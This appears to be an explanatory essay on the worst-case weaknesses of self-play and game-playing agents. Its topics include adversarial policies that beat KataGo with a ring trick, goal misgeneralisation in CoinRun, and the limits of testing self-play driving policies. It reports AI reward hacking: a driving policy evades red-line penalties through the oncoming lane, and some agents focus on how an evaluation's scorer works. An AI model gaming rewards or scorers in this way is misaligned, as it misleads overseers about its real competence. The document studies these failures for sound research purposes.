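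In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the models tested in July showed almost no improvement even over 30 games and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. One problem was a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a random player. They also tried few of the possible decks, although they had games to spare for experiments.

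The title of that report also soon became outdated. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models have scored above the median human on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra, and they occasionally match the top human score. The human scores come from 13 people who completed the study and had varying experience with the game.

A high score could still come from playing well in the first game. Epoch AI therefore also gives models only two games, tells them that both count, and compares the result with their usual score:

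learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games without practice

A model that achieves 14 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 5. The learning score is better evidence of learning than a high score alone, because the same model plays under both conditions. In July, models' learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 5 in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had scored between 2 and 3.

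It is harder to say whether people learn more than the agents do. Epoch AI couldn't make its participants forget the game and start again, so it compared their last two games with their first two. People knew the early games didn't count, which could make their improvement look larger, though the researchers saw no sign that anyone had wasted those games. An outside audit in July found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and that the set-up might underestimate what the agents could learn.

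Astra's success shows why it matters how a player improves. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that Astra had scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human participant had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure. Finding the card was a legitimate way to win, but agents can look up every card in the game, so Astra may have discovered the card's power by reading about it rather than by playing.

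A week later, Ou and Simon Chen reported rapid progress in another card game, *Slay the Spire*, and its sequel. Models that could barely win a few months earlier now won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. People have written about the original game at length, so these wins are weaker evidence of learning during play than the gains in *Earthborne Rangers*.

Those gains also depend on the notes and records from a single run. The people in Epoch AI's study could return to the game a month later and remember much of what they had learned. Claude Opus 5.5 starts each new run without its earlier notes, so it has to relearn how to reach the five extra objectives unless someone gives it the notes or trains it on its games.

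## Losing to opponents who look for weaknesses

A player who can't learn from a loss can fall for the same trick in every game once an opponent finds it. Most of the opponents counted in an agent's win rate weren't looking for such a trick. *Average-case strength* is how well a player does across a group of opponents, such as everyone on a ranking ladder. *Worst-case strength* is how well the player does against the opponent who beats them most often. An agent that always beats 999 out of 1,000 opponents and always loses to the last one has an average win rate of 99.9% and a worst-case win rate of 0%. If that last opponent publishes the method and others use it, the average will fall too.

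Game theorists measure worst-case strength by *exploitability*:

exploitability = best responder's average result − average result under perfect play

A best responder uses the most effective strategy against one particular player. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, perfect play averages 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest. It gains an average of 0.25 per game, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chose rock would have an exploitability of 1, and one who mixed all three evenly would have an exploitability of 0.

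Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can calculate a best response to a Go program. Researchers instead train an opponent, called an *adversarial policy*, to beat one particular agent and measure how often the opponent wins. The results give a minimum for the agent's exploitability, because a better attacker might win more often. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that an agent has no serious weakness.

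### What self-play guarantees

Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average strategy so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

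The proof assumes that both players find an exact best response in every round, and that the rounds never end. Under those conditions, if a player misjudged a position and the opponent could gain from it, the opponent's next best response would exploit the mistake, and the player would have to correct it. Training a large network meets neither condition, because the network only gets somewhat better at beating recent opponents, using a limited sample of games, and then training stops. AlphaZero also plays only against its latest version, so a mistake can go uncorrected if that version never plays towards the misjudged position.

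Self-play can still work well in simpler games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that opponents trained to exploit an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker gained less as the agent's self-play continued. *GARIP* (2026) describes tests on board games such as Connect Four and Othello. Where strategies did not beat one another in a circle, plain self-play was harder to exploit than the alternatives, and a newly trained attacker won only 25% of games. But these attackers trained for just 400 rounds, so longer training might have exposed more weaknesses.

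Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. This gave reason to expect a program that beats every professional to also beat anyone the professionals beat.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested that expectation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which David Wu developed using AlphaZero-style self-play. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

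The attacker began with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The researchers also changed the tree search to take the opponent's replies from KataGo's network instead of the attacker's own, so the attacker could plan for mistakes that KataGo would make but a good player wouldn't.

To give the attacker some chance of winning, Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

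The first successful attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. These wins depended on a technicality, and after the researchers added a rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

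They trained another attacker against the patched program, this time using 14% as much computing as KataGo. It found a weakness in how KataGo judges which stones are safe, and this also worked against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

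Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players, yet their adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at that setting. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's average result was 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. Perfect players who took each colour equally often would average 0 against each other. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 0.95, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

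More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defense, since ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The win rate in the last row is also imprecise. It comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The attacker beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so Go at a very high level is less transitive than researchers had thought.

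### Counting around a ring

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties. A group is normally safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The attacker gets KataGo to build a group of stones that forms a closed ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes an example. The attacker plays badly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. Around move 20 the attacker begins a small group that looks dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones eventually form a ring around such a group. From move 74 the attacker uses the apparently dead stones to help surround the ring, taking more than 100 moves to do so. KataGo typically estimates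 its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, gave a simplified explanation. The network may have learned to judge a group by following its stones in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring has four liberties and the count goes around it three times, the total is twelve, and a group in serious danger looks safe.

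This is Wu's best guess about the network's method, and nobody has fully confirmed it. It would explain why self-play did not correct the mistake. Large rings are rare in normal games, and some survive anyway, so the faulty method gives the right answer in over 99.9% of cases. A couple of years earlier, Wu had noticed that other Go networks misjudged rings. The attack showed that an opponent could force such positions.

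Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 simulations per move.

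The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it often mispredicted the other programs' moves. People could adapt its strategy more easily, and have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

### Three attempts at a defence

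From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring under attack. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which an agent practises against attacks or the positions they produce. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences against attackers trained after each defence was in place.

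The researchers ran their own version of adversarial training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's games in each round were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The researchers' remaining defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising that a large group is a ring. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained one by self-play until it could win two out of three games against professionals.

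| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | the same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
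| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The later version of KataGo had 16 times as much search, so the fall from 65% to 56% isn't evidence that the program became safer. The nine rounds gave some protection. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the defended program's computing, won easily at 512 simulations but rarely won at 4,096. The last attacker in the series, which had more training, still won 42% of games at a much higher number of simulations.

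The vision transformer's losses are good evidence that convolutional networks aren't the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes, because an agent that only plays against opponents that choose moves the way it does has little incentive to explore unusual positions. A much larger transformer might still do better.

In the gift attack, the attacker gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's that had been dead comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking moves that the rule forbids. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the ring attack.

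Defending against a known attack took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. But the defender has to remove every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Rings vary in size, in the eyes they contain and in the stones inside them, and KataGo can misplay each variation in a different way. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, whereas training KataGo on one variation often didn't protect it against the next.

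No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ring attack on KataGo's newest networks. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers were training transformer networks in September 2026. An earlier transformer had the same weakness, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that needs no trained attacker to search for situations where an agent fails. It collects varied failures, which could help with the problem of attackers that settle on a single trick. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attacker that removes some of an agent's legal actions in small poker games and similar settings. The agents played much worse and didn't recover with more training. Ordinary opponents can't forbid moves, so this is weaker evidence about losing to legal play.

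Training against a population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, is a more promising defence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in which agents trained in a league or with PSRO, a neural-network version of Double Oracle, were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained without an opponent. However, the task was not Go, and a fairer test would compare a league with plain self-play.

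### Preparing for a named opponent

Human experts have exploitable habits too, and their rivals study them. In the 2000 world chess championship, Vladimir Kramnik answered Garry Kasparov's favourite first move with the Berlin Defence, which often exchanges queens early and avoids the sharp attacks at which Kasparov excelled. Kasparov saw the problem after the first game in which Kramnik used it, but couldn't solve it. He won none of the four games in which it appeared, and lost the title without winning a game in the match.

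People also prepare to play against programs. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 after studying it for months. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18.5 points. Many experts had thought that winning even one game would be a good result for him.

Shin resigned the first game after an unfamiliar move by KataGo. Two days later KataGo opened in the same corner, and Shin changed his reply. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he then chose a long, well-studied sequence that settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. He told Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) that before the third game he had noticed KataGo tended to continue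 similarly after a certain opening move, and that he chose his own with this in mind. He also gave up his usual style to play defensively.

Accounts of the match describe careful territorial play and no ring attack. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won. The results show that a program's worst-case strength can be far below its average-case strength, though they don't measure the gap exactly because the versions and settings differed.

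### Who notices the trick

A person who lost a huge ring of stones that had looked safe would probably watch for rings in the next game. KataGo lost this way hundreds of times in a row because its weights were fixed and it kept no memory of earlier games. Its developers had to notice the problem and retrain it. Noticing a weakness isn't always enough to fix it, as Kasparov found, but Shin changed his approach after one loss.

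The comparison isn't entirely fair to KataGo, because nobody has measured a grandmaster's exploitability in the same way. That would require a challenger to play the grandmaster thousands of times, look up their move in any position, and erase their memory after every game. Most experts would probably lose repeatedly to some prepared line under those conditions, though the challenger might have to play quite well to exploit it. No known trick lets weak amateurs regularly beat champions, although plenty of people have had reason to look for one.

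Every copy of a KataGo network has the same flaw, so an attacker can practise against one copy and then use the trick against others. Different programs can also share a flaw if their developers trained them in similar ways. Two grandmasters usually have different weaknesses, and Kramnik's preparation for Kasparov wouldn't have worked equally well against everyone.

People can share mistakes too, because they learn from the same teachers and books. For decades, Go professionals thought it was usually bad to invade a corner at the 3-3 point very early in the game, until programs played the move successfully. But by avoiding it, they gave up only a small advantage, not enough for a beginner to beat them.

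### Did KataGo ever understand Go?

Some people take the ring attack as proof that KataGo's skill was an illusion. The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the milder conclusion in its title, on the grounds that strong human players can beat the best programs. The argument against real understanding goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who understands Go knows that an opponent can capture a ring like any other group.
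2. KataGo rates its position as nearly certain to win when it is about to lose a ring.
3. Therefore KataGo doesn't understand when a group is in danger.
4. Judging whether groups are in danger is central to Go.
5. Therefore KataGo doesn't understand Go.

The third step goes too far. KataGo judges ordinary groups better than any professional, and its search applies the rules of capture correctly when it reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues also found signs that the fault is confined to part of the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Adversarial training changed the activations in the same places. These results suggest where the error arises but don't fully explain it.

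KataGo probably hadn't learned the rule that each liberty counts once. A person who knows this rule can apply it to a ring of any shape, but KataGo could learn to handle one kind of ring and then lose to another. Similarly, the Nim agents hadn't learned the nim-sum.

Others reply that every finite player has gaps, and that KataGo's were bound to turn up once someone looked hard enough. There is good evidence for the general point. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that researchers checked two top programs for the board game Awari against a database of perfect play. The programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, although people had assumed they were almost perfect.

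Being finite doesn't make gaps inevitable, though, since a few lines of code can play Nim perfectly. Gaps are to be expected in games like Go that have no known short solution. But finiteness doesn't explain why KataGo's gap was in something beginners can learn in minutes, or why it remained after more than a year of training on examples. The way KataGo learned is a better explanation for both.

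## What the differences imply for deploying such agents

A Go program that misjudges a ring of stones only loses a game. A driving program with a comparable gap could kill someone, so people who want to use one need to decide how much its test results tell them. A common way of reasoning treats the agent like a newly qualified expert:

1. The agent outperforms experts in tests.
2. The situations it will meet in use resemble the tests.
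3. Where they don't, it will falter as an expert would, by noticing that something is wrong, slowing down or asking for help.
4. Therefore people can trust it as they would trust an expert.

This reasoning often works for people. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and relies on the learner's general understanding of the world to cover everything the test leaves out. An agent may lack that understanding, so each of the first three claims needs its own evidence.

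### Agents in real races

The claim that agents outperform experts in tests is the easiest to check, and it is often at least roughly true. Drone racing is a more demanding test than a video game because the agent must cope with real sensors and real air. By 2023, a drone flown by a reinforcement-learning policy had beaten champion pilots around a track. In 2025, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), a drone from Delft University of Technology became the first to beat human champions in an international competition, the A2RL championship in Abu Dhabi.

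At the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, describes Kim waiting for the drone to make a mistake. In the deciding race, the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover (DroneLife, 2026).

A final decided in the last race is weak evidence that either side is better. *On Your Own* (2026) reports that another autonomous drone matched professional pilots in a controlled setting and in an arena without tracking equipment. The best drones therefore seem about as fast as the best pilots. But a race has a marked course, and a drone that crashes loses only the race. These results are a poor guide to how the same drone would fly through an unfamiliar building, where recovering from a bump might matter more than speed.

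### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 test games and loses none. If it has a probability p of losing each game, and the games are independent, then:

probability of no losses = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If p is 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 tests without a loss is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher loss rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the tests put the loss rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For any large number n of clean tests, this upper limit is about 3/n.

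Showing that a driving agent crashes less often than people do takes a lot of testing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. To show with 95% confidence that an agent crashes less often than the national figure, a tester would need about 2.4 million km without a crash. For the San Francisco figure, about 74,000 km would be enough, but the agent would have to drive them in San Francisco.

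The 0.3% limit likewise applies only to situations drawn the same way as the test games. Suppose an agent always fails in a kind of situation that comes up in one in 1,000 test games. The probability that it never comes up in 1,000 test games is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that situation makes up one in 20 cases in actual use, the agent will fail 5% of the time, about 17 times the 0.3% limit. An opponent who can create that situation at will can push the failure rate much higher, as KataGo's attackers did.

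A million more tests of the same kind would lower the limit but wouldn't make the tests more like the agent's eventual use. The games also have to be independent, because a thousand nearly identical games provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones.

### Running past the coin

A reinforcement-learning agent can stay competent in a new situation while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. People who expect an agent to falter in an unfamiliar situation usually imagine that it will become hesitant or clumsy instead.

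Their main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen collection. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

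During training, running to the right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer the coin. More training of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and still learned the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues then examined the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, continuing to move right even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy seems to have learned to go right, while the value function seems to have learned to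 assign high value to being at the wall, so neither had learned the intended goal.

A formal definition separates goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a fixed rule without one. If the path is more probable under a goal but earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

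You could object that nobody told the agent what the coin was for. In one of the researchers' mazes, even a person might not know what the designers wanted. The agent had trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A person could have asked which one mattered, but the agent could only move around the maze.

The CoinRun agent is strong evidence against assuming that an agent will slow down or signal a problem when its situation changes. It did neither, and someone watching it jump over obstacles would have had little reason to worry until it passed the coin. People don't always signal a problem either. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound. The assumption may hold better for reasoning models, which can sometimes revise their view of a game's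 rules as they play.

### Working with people instead of copies

An agent that wrongly expects a person to play well can still do better than it expected when competing against them, but worse when cooperating with them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain this with two examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive one, the agent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it chooses a move that earns the team 8 points if the partner responds correctly, but the partner responds differently and the team gets 1. Beating people at Go or StarCraft is therefore little evidence that an agent will work well with them.

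Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used recordings of people playing together to train two models to imitate human players. They used one as a training partner for some agents and the other as a stand-in for a human partner in the tests.

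Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a stand-in for a human, they struggled to score as well as a program that imitated people. An agent trained with a model of a human did much better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but it was weaker.

In one example of failed coordination, the best plan is for the person to put the last onion in the pot while the agent fetches a dish. The person goes for a dish instead, but the agent predicts that they will turn back for the onion, so it keeps going for a dish too.

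Copies can also develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must help one another with a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. Other agents may not share such a code either. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero, out of a possible 25.

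In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory paired people with a learned agent trained specifically to play with unfamiliar teammates. Participants played one series of games with this agent and another with a rule-based bot, without knowing which was which.

The scores did not differ statistically, but people generally disliked the learned partner. According to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well. A tester who looked only at the scores would have missed this dislike, which could matter a great deal in use because people may overrule or stop using a partner they can't predict.

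### Driving learned entirely by self-play

The strongest evidence that self-play can prepare an agent to deal with others it hasn't trained with comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, without human driving data. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of experience, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

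One network controlled up to 150 road users in each simulated world, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so they behaved differently. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. The network received the weights of the vehicle it controlled but not those of the others, so it had to cope with drivers whose behaviour it couldn't predict. The designers also added noise to what each vehicle observed and how it moved.

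The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on three driving benchmarks built by other groups: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. Many of the test situations came from recordings of real traffic and contained real sensor errors. The tests covered both left-hand and right-hand traffic, and the other vehicles followed rules unlike the policy's own. The policy beat the best previous system on each benchmark, even though each of those systems was specialized for its benchmark.

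The researchers also judged that most of the policy's collisions were not its fault. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%. They considered only five of these, or one in about 8,800 scenarios, to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another vehicle drove into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way. They attributed none of its 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios to the policy. These are the researchers' own judgements, but they published videos of every reported infraction so that others could check.

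In a longer evaluation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the distance that American drivers cover per police-reported crash. These results are strong evidence that self-play agents can perform well among agents other than their own copies. They also suggest that training conditions don't have to match deployment exactly, as long as they vary in the right ways.

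The evidence for the comparison with human drivers is much weaker than the benchmark results. In the long evaluation, the researchers used the same policy to control every vehicle, reduced the noise, and set all the vehicles to prioritise safety. Human drivers share the road with people who drive differently from them and are not always careful. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios also last only 8 to 14 seconds each. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, and that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the policy to it.

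There has been some progress on perception since then. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving behaviour learned by self-play carried over to real-world observations after a little adaptation. The tests used simulation and real-world benchmarks, so the result supports the case for such agents but does not show that they are safe on a public road.

Other recent results suggest that the variety in Gigaflow's training matters more than self-play itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested self-play policies trained without Gigaflow's random reward weights. A policy with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among vehicles that followed a standard rule-based traffic model. That higher rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps. This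 doesn't contradict Gigaflow's results, because Gigaflow trained for more than ten times as many steps. The paper credits Gigaflow's random weights with narrowing the gap. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training a single car in mixed traffic and finds no consistent advantage for self-play, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use it in a real car. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of driving, so the result mainly shows that the method isn't easy to reproduce with fewer resources.

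Their closer tests also show that copies can learn from one another to avoid collisions in a way that a human driver with right of way wouldn't expect. In 63 scenarios, one vehicle approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, which puts the collision rate in such situations below about 5% with 95% confidence. But in 59% of cases the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the yield lines changed the outcome in only one scenario.

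This is partly because the designers hadn't rewarded vehicles for yielding at those lines. *SPACeR* (2025) nevertheless names such divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges in putting self-play drivers on real roads.

The Tartu policy also exploited a loophole in its training reward. It lost reward for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. It differs from goal misgeneralisation because the policy was earning the reward as its designers had written it, whereas the CoinRun agent missed its reward.

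METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found reasoning-model agents that seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer in an evaluation worked. This is largely a different problem from coping with unfamiliar situations, but it matters for the claim that an agent outperforms experts in tests, because a score is poor evidence of skill if an agent can raise it without doing the task.

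### Varied training

More varied training makes an agent more likely to have met situations like those it will face in use, but there is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, an agent trained to find cheese in a corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

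As in other games, varied training helps mainly with the features that designers think to vary. *CoinRun* also describes an agent, ACE, that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information and generalised to the intended goal. This approach might help with shortcuts the designers missed, but success in one simple game is limited evidence.

Designers can vary the training partners of agents that will work with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four *Overcooked* agents with 25 people. Only the agent trained on a varied set of conventions scored above the average for teams with an expert human partner, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

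Training an agent with partners who use different techniques doesn't necessarily teach it to respect what a partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with varied partners but ignored a person trying to make tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The training partners had cooperated in different ways, but none had an unusual preference about what to cook.

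Designers can also tailor training to a particular place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) proposes self-play on maps of the city where the agent will drive, so that it can adapt without recordings of local drivers. This can prepare the agent for the city's road layout, but the other vehicles in training may still not behave as local drivers do.

### Warnings and handovers

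People expect an expert to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and a separate detection program could do some of this for an agent. Its usefulness depends partly on how rare unfamiliar situations are. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 situations are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 99% of them but also raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar situations. It will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alarms will be correct, so the people who receive them may start to ignore them.

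In CoinRun, a detector that looked for strange objects would probably have found none, because the coin, the obstacles and the wall were all familiar from training and only their arrangement had changed. The agent's value estimate wouldn't have helped either, since the coin had no discernible effect on it.

If a detector gives a useful warning, the agent can slow down or hand control to a person. This comes closest to an expert asking for help, but it works only if there is enough time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds, and a racing drone that has just hit a gate has far less time. The person also needs to be good at handling the situation. Someone who supervises a reliable agent gets little practice with the rare cases it can't handle, so their intuition about those cases may be poor too.

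A handover can also take place between two automated systems. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid planner that normally relies on a rule-based program, which proposes 15 ways to continue and estimates the outcome of each. If all of them would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the hybrid hands control to a self-play policy. This works well when the rule-based program can detect that it has no good option. It offers less protection if a proposal looks safe because the program has wrongly predicted what another driver will do.

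### Tests that sample situations

Testers need to choose situations deliberately, as well as count successes, to find out whether the tests resemble an agent's later use. Distelzweig and colleagues drew two sets of 1,000 scenarios from the same collection of recorded traffic, one at random and the other made up of difficult interactions, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. A planner scored zero in a scenario if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its destination. Otherwise its score depended on comfort and lane-keeping. The table gives average scores out of 100, with a standard rule-based model controlling the other vehicles.

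| Planner | Random scenarios | Difficult interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 63.7 | 24.0 |
| Self-play policy | 58.8 | 46.7 |
| Hybrid of the two | 65.8 | 48.5 |

The rule-based program beats the self-play policy on the random scenarios but loses to it on the difficult ones. An organisation that tested only on the random scenarios might pick the program that handles a busy junction much worse. The researchers also varied the other drivers and found that the self-play policy relied on traffic behaving like copies of itself.

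A test that covers more kinds of situation needs more trials to support the same claim about each. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 0.3% of the time in one kind of situation, a tester needs about 1,000 trials without a failure. Doing this for ten kinds takes about 10,000. The tester also has to identify the ten kinds beforehand, and a search for failures, like the one that produced the ring attack on KataGo, can reveal kinds that nobody had thought to include.
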